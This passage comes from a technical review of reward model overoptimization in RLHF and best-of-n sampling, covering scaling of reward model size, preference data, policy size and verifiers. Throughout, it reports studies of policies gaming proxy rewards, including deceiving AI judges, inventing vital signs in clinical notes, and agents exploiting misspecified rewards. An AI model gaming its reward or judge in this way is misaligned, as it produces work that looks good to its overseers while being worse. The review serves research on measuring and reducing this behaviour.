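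The simplest of their results uses the largest factor by which the comparator raises the probability of any response. If the comparator writes only the best tenth of the initial policy's responses, this factor, C, is 10. Apart from constant factors, and with scores between 0 and 1, the average true score of best-of-n falls short of the comparator's by at most

e^(−n/C) + ε√n

The first term is the risk that none of the n samples is good enough, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the damage from the proxy's errors. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, and so multiply the mean squared error by up to n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from 0.40 at n = 10 to 0.08 at n = 46, then rises to 0.32 at n = 1,000 and 1.0 at n = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing.

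The bound describes the worst case, and proxies with the same ε can behave very differently. An ε of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.01, so choosing by the proxy never loses more than 0.02. It could also mean that the proxy is exact except for one response in 10,000, which it overrates by 1. Best-of-10,000 would include such a response about 63% of the time. So we can't tell from the average error on ordinary responses where true quality peaks.

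The largest factor is often very large, because a good policy may make a few responses far more likely. Huang and colleagues therefore also use the factor's average over the comparator's responses, which can be much smaller. Under this weaker kind of coverage, the guarantee for best-of-n is worse. In some cases, even with the ideal n, best-of-n has a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, while the best possible method achieves ε. For an error ε of 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

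They attribute the problem to a conflict in choosing n, which must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid the proxy's errors. Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, controls the two separately. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring response, it accepts a response with a probability that grows linearly with its score above a cutoff. A second parameter limits how much more likely any response can become, so drawing more samples can't push the method's performance below a fixed guarantee. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the pessimistic method didn't decline. However, the ideal value of the second parameter depends on the proxy's error and the coverage, and developers usually know neither.

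### Goodhart effects and the fitted coefficients

Gao and colleagues relate their two coefficients to the classification of Goodhart effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | the proxy differs from the goal, so selection also favours the difference | choosing basketball players by height alone |
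| Extremal | the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | answers so long that extra length no longer helps |
| Causal | proxy and goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other | padding an answer because informative answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | someone deliberately games the proxy | a policy that manipulates its reward model |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes the regressional kind as the easiest to overcome. A developer who knows the two variances can discount the proxy score by the fraction derived above. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

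Gao and colleagues interpret α as a measure of regressional error. Since the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, the difference between its slope and α shows how much of the proxy's rise is due to noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal error, so a smaller β would suggest a more robust reward model. They expect causal error to behave much like regressional error. They consider their models too weak for adversarial behaviour and warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable of it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, policies learned to deceive AI judges with invented rules, which seems closer to adversarial behaviour.

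Only the noise formula and its consequence, that independent normal noise can't make quality fall, are derived. The links to α and β are interpretation. The toy model with quadratic quality gives those links some support for best-of-n, because in that model α depends only on how well the proxy ranks ordinary responses and β depends only on how badly the proxy extrapolates.

The interpretation is weaker for reinforcement learning. In that formula, α is the gain per unit of d when d = 1, not the slope at the start, and its value depends on the unit of distance. Measuring KL distance in bits instead of nats doesn't change the curve, but the new α combines the old α and β. A change in α between two reinforcement learning runs therefore can't be attributed to noise alone.

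## How reward model size and preference data move the peak

A developer can't set α and β directly, but can choose the size of the reward model and how many preference comparisons to collect for it. Gao and colleagues varied both and found that the coefficients change in a regular way with reward model size. More data also helped, but they found no equally clear trend for it. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a trend for the effect of data.

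### Larger reward models

The main experiment varied only the size of the proxy reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the policy and the number of comparisons fixed. For best-of-n, α and β each followed a roughly logarithmic trend, changing by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew.

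In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold score at d = 1 and is the same for all reward model sizes, so the fitted curves meet at 1 nat and separate afterwards. If a larger reward model lowers β by 0.1, its gold score is higher by 0.1·d·log d, which is 0.14 at 4 nats and 0.8 at 25 nats. Someone who compared reward models only at small budgets would find little difference between them.

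A lower β makes the peak both later and higher. The values below are illustrative and assume α = 1 for both methods.

| β | Best-of-n: peak budget | Best-of-n: height | Reinforcement learning: peak budget | Reinforcement learning: height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 nats (n ≈ 6) | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 nats (n ≈ 12) | 0.63 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 nats (n ≈ 43) | 0.83 | 106 nats | 3.09 |

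For best-of-n, halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples its KL distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak moves much faster.

The logarithmic trend can't continue forever, because if β fell by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at some finite size and the formula would have no peak. The sweep also makes large proxies look somewhat better than they are. The largest had half as many parameters as the 6-billion-parameter gold model and belonged to the same family, so it could copy the source of its labels more closely than any reward model can copy people.

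### The number of comparisons

To test the effect of data, Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of size and data. More data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the trends in α and β were less clean than those for size.

Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, larger models generally improved faster, but they did not need many fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues add that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artifact of their setup.

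They also checked whether the small datasets had given the reward models too few training steps. Always guessing 50% gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons takes as many steps as those four passes, but it lowered the loss to 0.655. The extra passes also left the gold score after optimization unchanged, so the reward models were limited by the number of different comparisons rather than the number of training steps.

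Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through more data. They plotted validation loss against the gold score of best-of-1,000 and called the result weak evidence for the hypothesis. If it held, a developer could use an inexpensive test on held-out comparisons to decide whether to pay for a larger model or for more labels.

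### A ceiling set by the data

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true quality a policy can possibly gain from M comparisons, whichever reward model one trains on them. They imagine a large stock of responses whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the scores or the prompt. A policy then sees the results and the prompt, and picks a response while staying within K nats of an initial policy that knows nothing about the scores. Its average gain is at most

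σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula gives the limit of σ√(2K) from the previous section. The data term comes from a separate argument:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The scores are independent, so the comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, and picking one of those gains nothing on average.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt.
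3. The policy can't do better than pick the best of these. The highest of N normal draws lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

The logarithm appears because each new draw is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far. If p is 1% and σ is 1, the ceiling is 3.26 with 10,000 comparisons, 3.90 with 100,000 and 4.45 with a million.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, so 20,000 comparisons can fully rank 200 responses. The policy then draws a random subset of the suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked one. When M and K are large, this gains about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The square root inside the logarithm halves the data term, so the guarantee and the ceiling differ by a factor of about √2 at most. Noisy labels don't change the rate of growth, but the policy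 needs more comparisons before the noise averages out. Together, these results give the paper's scaling law, in which the gain grows like √min{log M, K}.

The independence assumption is strong, because developers train reward models to generalize from the responses people compared to similar ones that nobody compared. In the theory, only p reflects this generalization, and Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure. The ceiling is therefore better read as a prediction about the shape of the curve than as a hard limit on what a real reward model can achieve.

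The theory also doesn't describe a fall in the true score. As K increases, the ceiling rises and then stays level. The proxy in the proof is the average true score of a response given all the comparison results, so a policy's expected proxy score always equals its expected true score, and optimizing the proxy can't reduce the expected true score. It can fall only if the proxy uses its data less well than this ideal one.

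### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and the gold model judged them in 300 separate pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons.

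They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the peak, which is the highest average gold score at any n. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to ten peaks, trying several candidates for f. R² is the share of the variation in peak height that a fit explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
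| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out a peak that grows in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √log M from log M, particularly in the main setting, where the R² values are 0.992 and 0.990 and a statistical test showed no difference. With noisy labels, about a third of which differ from the exact ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

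√log M and log M are hard to separate because they are almost linear functions of each other over this range. If both curves pass through the same values at M = 600 and M = 300,000, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. Even at 3 million comparisons, √log M would predict 1.30 times that rise and log M 1.37 times. The preference for √log M is therefore based more on the theory than on the fits.

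Both forms imply strongly diminishing returns from more preference data. Under √log M, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000 does. Neither form has a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, which supports the suspicion that Gao and colleagues' threshold was specific to their setup.

Aouad and colleagues increased M, the number of comparisons, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, and updated the proxy once per 600 comparisons. The datasets therefore ranged from two prompts and one update to 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. Because the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together, the experiment can't separate their benefits. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts may gain less than the curve suggests.

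### How far to optimize with a given dataset

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget K in line with log(pM). With a smaller K, the policy misses possible gains. With a larger one, the data can't support any further gain, and the developer risks overoptimization.

Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify 2.3 more nats of KL distance. For best-of-n, the KL distance is roughly log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. If quality peaks at n = 50 with 10,000 comparisons, a developer with 100,000 could try n = 500. Nobody knows p in practice, so the rule can only adjust a KL budget that already works. It also gives no budget for reinforcement learning, which typically uses many more nats for the same improvement.

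The fits support this advice only indirectly, because they test the height of the peak, not its location. In Gao and colleagues' parabola, the peak's height is α/2 times the d at which it occurs. If α stayed the same as the dataset grew, a height proportional to √log M would put the peak at a KL distance proportional to log M, as recommended. But Gao and colleagues found no clean trend for α as data increased, so this link between height and location is uncertain.

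### Renewing the reward model

Developers can also spread the comparisons over several rounds of training, with a new reward model for each round. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of βd log k from k rounds if α and β stay the same. They note that the gain doesn't depend on α, so training new reward models shouldn't recover what a policy loses to random noise in the proxy.

If every round covers the same distance δ, the total distance is kδ and the formula simplifies to kδ(α − β log δ). The fourth round should then add as much as the first.

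*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports experiments that can be compared with this prediction, although it doesn't fit the formula to its results. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers varied which comparisons they kept, how they combined the reward models, and which policy they started each round from. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

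The best results came from keeping all the comparisons and restarting from the initial policy each round. The gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats in the first round, but by the fourth it remained positive even at high KL distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

These results don't match the formula's assumptions. A policy that restarts each time doesn't accumulate distance, so its gains come from better reward models, whereas the formula keeps α and β fixed. Continuing from the latest policy is closer to what Gao and colleagues assumed, but it gave the worst results. Those policies overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Starting between the old and new policies led to steady improvement on average,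 but the most overoptimized runs still didn't recover.

The experiment is still not a fair test of βd log k. The predicted gain depends on each round stopping before its peak, but these rounds ran past it, so a run that continued from the latest policy started from one that had already gotten worse. A fair test would stop each round before its peak and check whether equal distances produce equal gains.

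### Which responses to label

The repeated rounds also suggest that the kind of responses compared matters, as well as the number of comparisons. When the researchers discarded older data, the round-four reward model was trained on comparisons for only 1,000 instructions, as in round one. It still prevented the collapse seen in round one, although this configuration had only four seeds. The new comparisons came from optimized policies, so they covered the kinds of responses that the first reward model had scored incorrectly.

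*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect. Dandapanthula and colleagues use a small number of trusted labels to correct an AI judge before training a policy against it, and ask which outputs to label. Researchers usually label a sample from the initial policy. The paper's method, *envelope sampling*, first optimizes a policy against the uncorrected judge and then samples from that policy, with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

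One experiment used trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The policy could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Its error rate was initially 3.1%, but tilting it towards the uncorrected judge's preferences raised this rate to 37.7%. The error rate stayed above 33% when the judge was corrected with 256 labels on the initial policy's answers, but fell to 2.1% when the 256 labels came from envelope sampling.

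The initial policy rarely gives a wrong answer, so its samples rarely show that the judge overrates wrong answers. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws with envelope sampling, compared with more than 14,000 from the initial policy. The ratio of about 31 is close to one divided by the initial error rate, as the paper's theory predicts.

In the second, more realistic experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the judge gave credit for documented vital signs even when the model had invented them. An AI model standing in for a physician labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to revise the judge's instructions. Training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the initial policy, but the share ended at 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

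The two experiments show that datasets of the same size can lead to very different curves, which limits what M can predict. Both experiments corrected an existing judge, so they don't show how much the method would help when training a reward model from scratch.

### Ensembles

A developer can also train an ensemble of reward models and optimize their average or lowest score, instead of renewing a single model. If each model overrates different responses, averaging reduces the errors. Taking the minimum is stricter, because a response scores highly only if every model rates it highly. Neither method removes errors that all the models share, so an ensemble would probably delay the peak but not remove it.

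*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests ensembles in Gao and colleagues' synthetic setting. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In the experiments with repeated rounds, averaging the reward models from all rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging and taking the minimum both worked considerably better. By the fourth round, their results came close to those from training a single reward model on all the comparisons.

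### Accuracy as a predictor of robustness

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Measuring accuracy takes much less compute than a sweep. If Gao and colleagues' hypothesis about validation loss were right, a test like this should also predict how well the reward model withstands optimization.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each as the gold model for the other nine. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this relative gain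 was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to policies of quite different quality, which counts against a strict version of the validation loss hypothesis.

The best test pairs depended on the optimization method. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the better response in a pair had a middling gold score and the worse one a low score. For reinforcement learning, the better response needed a high gold score and the worse one a middling score. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to reinforcement learning's stronger optimization, which moves the policy towards responses with higher gold scores, so the proxy's errors on those responses matter more.

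Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a better benchmark. They evaluated 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, where correct answers provide the gold score. For each, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024, fitted Gao and colleagues' parabola to the proxy and gold scores, and calculated

γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve.

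A γ of zero means the curves coincide. Calculating γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 scored responses, so they tested whether any of 16 benchmark designs that require less compute could predict it. The table gives results for one of their two policies. In the table, r² is the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explains.

| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
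|---|---|---|
| written by a human | one from an early GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| rewritten by GPT-4o | one from the same GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| rewritten by GPT-4o | three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| rewritten by GPT-4o | one from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| rewritten by GPT-4o | nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row shows the design of the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, which gives almost no information about γ. Its correct solutions were written by humans, average 219 tokens and leave out many steps, while the incorrect ones tend to be much longer. A reward model can therefore distinguish them by length without checking the mathematics. The best designs remove such clues and require the reward model to rank the correct solution above several different mistakes.

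The highest r² values may partly reflect luck, because they come from choosing the best of 16 designs using only 14 reward models. Designs that matched γ more closely also didn't always predict the final policy's performance better. One design with an r² of about 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for performance after reinforcement learning, while another reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues recommend using γ as a tool for benchmark design rather than as its goal.

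Also, γ measures the gap between the curves, not where the peak is. In the earlier example with independent normal noise, true quality always rises 64% as much as the proxy score, so γ is 0.56 at every budget even though true quality never falls.

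## How policy size moves the peak

For a given reward model, a larger policy writes better responses from the start, but it might also find the proxy's flaws sooner. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the peak budget, measured in KL distance. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the largest policy peaked after less than half as many training steps as the next largest. These results may not contradict each other, because KL distance and training steps are different measures of optimization.

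### Two policies with the same peak

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimizing each against a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy's gold score rose less between the start and the peak. But both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

They had expected a larger policy to gain less, but also to peak substantially earlier. The toy model of extrapolation in the theory section shows why. In that model, true quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. With the coefficients used there, it peaks at an average proxy score of 3.5, whichever policy writes the responses. A policy that starts at an average of 0 reaches that score after 6.25 nats and gains 1.25 in true quality. A better policy that starts at 0.5, with the same spread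 of scores, reaches it after 4.6 nats and gains only 0.92.

Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation based on viewing reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy would then model the human demonstrations more accurately but wouldn't search any harder for high scores. This doesn't fully explain the result, because in the toy model a better starting point alone makes the peak come earlier.

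The experiment is evidence against a large shift in the peak, but two policy sizes are too few to reveal a small one. The policies differed in size by a factor of five, whereas the proxies in the main experiment differed by a factor of 1,000. The peaks are also broad. If the larger policy had peaked at 4.6 nats instead of 6.25, its gold score at 6.25 nats would still have been within 3% of its maximum gain under either fitted formula. Gao and colleagues list a closer study of policy size as future work.

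In the runs with the 3-billion-parameter proxy, one policy was smaller than the proxy and the other was larger. The results were similar to those with the tiny proxy, so there was no sign that a policy overoptimizes sooner when it is larger than its reward model.

### Story writing with AI judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested four policy sizes on creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

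The experiment used two kinds of judge. A direct-answer judge names the better story immediately and was trained to imitate the gold labels. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.

The researchers used online DPO to train policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out and trained the policy towards the winners of the remaining pairs. Every ten steps, up to about step 460, they collected stories for a fixed set of prompts and calculated Elo ratings from the gold judge's comparisons.

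The table shows results with 4-billion-parameter judges. The last column is the highest gold rating reached with the direct-answer judge minus the highest reached with the reasoning judge.

| Policy | Peak with the reasoning judge | Lead of the direct-answer judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end of the run | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | near the end of the run | 113 (43 to 176) |
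| 4B | about step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | about step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of the four but also declined first. The 4-billion-parameter run showed overoptimization in the strict sense, because the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 during the fall from 803 to 501 described in an earlier section.

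The direct-answer judge produced no such early decline. Gold ratings peaked at 1,013 for the smallest policy, 1,488 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and 1,736 for the largest. The researchers fitted these ratings in a separate comparison, so they can't be compared with the 803. The two larger policies peaked at steps 420 and 450, near the end of their runs, so longer training might have moved their peaks.

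The researchers say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that the curves don't identify a mechanism. Each curve comes from a single training run, so the intervals in the table reflect uncertainty about the stored comparisons but not variation between training runs.

### Larger judges and more accurate judges

The same study varied the judge while keeping the policy at 4 billion parameters. With direct-answer judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the gold rating peaked at 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719, so a judge more than three times the policy's size still helped. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451). Both moved the policy's peak from about step 320 to step 440 or later. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models delay the peak.

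Whether it was better to put more parameters in the policy or in the judge depended on the kind of judge. The table compares two ways of dividing 12 billion parameters between them, based on the average of each run's five highest gold ratings.

| | Direct-answer judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B policy, 4B judge | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| 4B policy, 8B judge | 1,513 | 1,488 |

The researchers also fitted a formula to these averages for all 16 combinations of sizes and judge types. Doubling the policy's size added 176 points with direct-answer judges and 119 with reasoning judges, while doubling the judge's size added 136 and 116, respectively. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, and the researchers present it as a summary rather than a scaling law. Because it uses each run's best ratings, it doesn't show how soon a policy declines afterwards.

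The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on pairs of human-written stories more often than direct-answer judges of the same size did, but they were usually worse to train against. The direct-answer judges led to higher peaks in seven of the eight combinations of policy and judge size, and in five of these the interval excluded zero. Policies trained against the direct-answer judges also lost fewer points between the peak and the end of the run, an average of 60 compared with 130 for the reasoning judges.

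The same reversal appeared during the training of one reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the earlier version produced the better policy.

One reason is that the accuracy test uses stories written by people, while training uses the policy's own stories, which change as it learns. Another is that a wrong label alters the DPO update more for some pairs than for others, so two judges with the same error rate can train very different policies. The researchers didn't measure how much either effect contributed.

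The experiment can't show that reasoning itself did the harm, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The order was reversed before any judge training, when policies trained with the off-the-shelf Qwen3 model reached 542 if it reasoned and 476 if it answered directly.

### Doubts about the gold ratings

The gold judge is itself a direct-answer Qwen3 model, so it may give higher scores to policies trained with direct-answer judges. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold judge reasoned, and the reasoning judges did better. In both studies, the more successful proxies worked in the same way as the gold judge, so part of their advantage may have come from sharing its preferences.

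The similarity of the stories is another reason for doubt. When the policy and the direct-answer judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably rate them lower than a judge that sees one pair at a time.

The researchers checked the gold ratings with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They used 4-billion-parameter policies trained with 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges, each taken at its highest gold rating. For each training judge size, the new judge compared stories from the direct-answer and reasoning runs on 40 prompts. The direct-answer run won 17 of 40 comparisons for the smaller training judge and 25 of 40 for the larger, or 42 of 80 overall. The 95% interval for its win rate is 42% to 63%, and the researchers call the check inconclusive.

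The check does not show which kind of judge is better, but it suggests that the gold ratings exaggerate the difference. The gold ratings differed by 135 and 269 points, which on the Elo scale correspond to win rates of about 68% and 82%. A judge with the gold judge's preferences should have chosen the direct-answer run about 60 times out of 80. The check also covered only 4-billion-parameter policies, so the gold judge is still the only evidence for the largest policy's early peak.

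### Abrupt falls in smaller agents

Before these experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable policies exploit a proxy more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents from scratch in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

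For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, the fall was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In the clearest case, an agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. Suppose one car is joining ten others, and merging brings all eleven to 20 metres per second. If the car stops instead and the others drive at 25, the average speed rises to 22.7, but the stopped car never arrives.

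A larger network doesn't always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points. Network size and training time also had different effects. In another version, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward, but Pan and colleagues report no fall with increasing network size for a proxy of that kind.

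An abrupt fall makes it hard to predict how a large policy will behave from tests on small ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, smaller policy, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

Their experiments don't locate a peak budget for each size, so they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues. The starting points also differed. An agent trained from scratch may need a large network to learn the harmful strategy at all, whereas Gao and colleagues started with two language models that could already follow instructions.

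### Later tests with language models

Newer work supports the finding that larger policies gain less. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on three reasoning benchmarks shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. This may be partly because larger policies start with higher scores and have less room to improve. The smaller gains are also compatible with the story-writing results, where larger policies reached higher ratings, because a policy that starts higher can gain less and still finish higher.

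The early peak has less support. In the study of rubrics by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak verifier's reward ended at a similar level for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the reference panel scored the larger policies higher. The panel's reward was highest at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy. Step 400 was the last checkpoint of that run, so the 32B policy may not have peaked. These step numbers are imprecise because the declines were small. The checkpoint with the highest verifier reward, near the end of training, had only 0.45% to 1.81% less panel reward than the checkpoint at the peak.

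Other studies compare how often policies of different sizes game their reward, without locating a peak. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that answer safety questions about images. With the better of two reward designs, the gaming rate fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion. With a reward based only on outcomes, increasing the model's size didn't solve the problem, and the reward signal remained inverted even for the largest model.

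*Countdown-Code* (2026) concludes the opposite, that larger models and those specialized in coding are more vulnerable. However, its comparison on HumanEval is weak evidence about size because the three models have 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter coding model had the highest gaming rate, 41%, while the 8-billion-parameter model reached 17%. What the models had learned before training seems to matter more here than their size.

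### Steps against KL distance

Two policies that peak at the same KL distance will peak at different steps if one moves faster. The table shows what the three studies that measured peaks report on each axis.

| Study | Effect of a larger policy on the peak in steps | Effect on the peak in KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | later (inferred) | almost none |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reasoning judge | earlier | no reliable values |
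| Mahmoud and colleagues | no consistent effect | not given |

Only Gao and colleagues provide usable figures for both. Their larger policy covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, and its peak came at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's, so it must have needed more steps to get there.

The early peak in the story-writing study could still fit this if its largest policy moved unusually fast. If KL distance grew with the square of the number of steps, the 8-billion-parameter policy's peak at step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak at step 320 would lie at the same distance only if the larger policy had moved about six times as far at any given step. The available measurements from other studies suggest the opposite. The larger policy moved more slowly in Gao and colleagues' runs, and the smallest policy moved furthest in Rafailov and colleagues' direct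 preference training. Those studies used other training methods and settings, so they don't rule out the explanation.

The researchers in the story-writing study saved KL values for these runs, but they can't fully reconstruct how the values were processed and draw no conclusions from them. Repeating the two runs with unprocessed KL measurements would show whether the largest policy peaked at a smaller KL distance or only reached the same distance sooner.

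The kind of judge also seems to matter, because the largest policy declined early with the reasoning judge but not with the direct-answer judge. A developer who moves to a larger policy therefore can't assume that the smaller one's stopping step still applies, even with the same proxy. *SimHack* (2026) reports some success in predicting how the onset of gaming shifts with model size, though that onset is not the same as the peak in true quality.

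## Repeated sampling against imperfect tests

When the proxy is a verifier, a developer can resample until the verifier accepts an answer, then submit that answer. This amounts to best-of-n with only two possible proxy scores. Unlike best-of-n with a graded score, this method never becomes less accurate as n grows. But if the verifier accepts some wrong answers, accuracy levels off below 100%.

### How many accepted answers are correct

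For a given problem, let c be the chance that a sample is correct and f the chance that the verifier accepts an incorrect one. Assume for now that the verifier accepts every correct sample. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability c, and both incorrect and accepted with probability (1 − c)f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

c / (c + (1 − c)f).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Each new sample has the same c and f regardless of how many rejections came before it, so an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. More attempts only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something. If s = c + (1 − c)f is the chance of acceptance per sample, the chance of submitting a correct answer within n attempts is

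(c/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ),

which rises towards c/s and never falls. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the same formula holds if the developer draws all n samples and picks one of the accepted answers at random.

The table shows what happens when f = 0.05.

| c | Accepted answers that are correct | Average attempts until the first acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.9 |
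| 0.05 | 51% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 20 |

On the hardest of these problems, even a verifier that catches 95% of wrong answers accepts about 50 wrong answers for every correct one.

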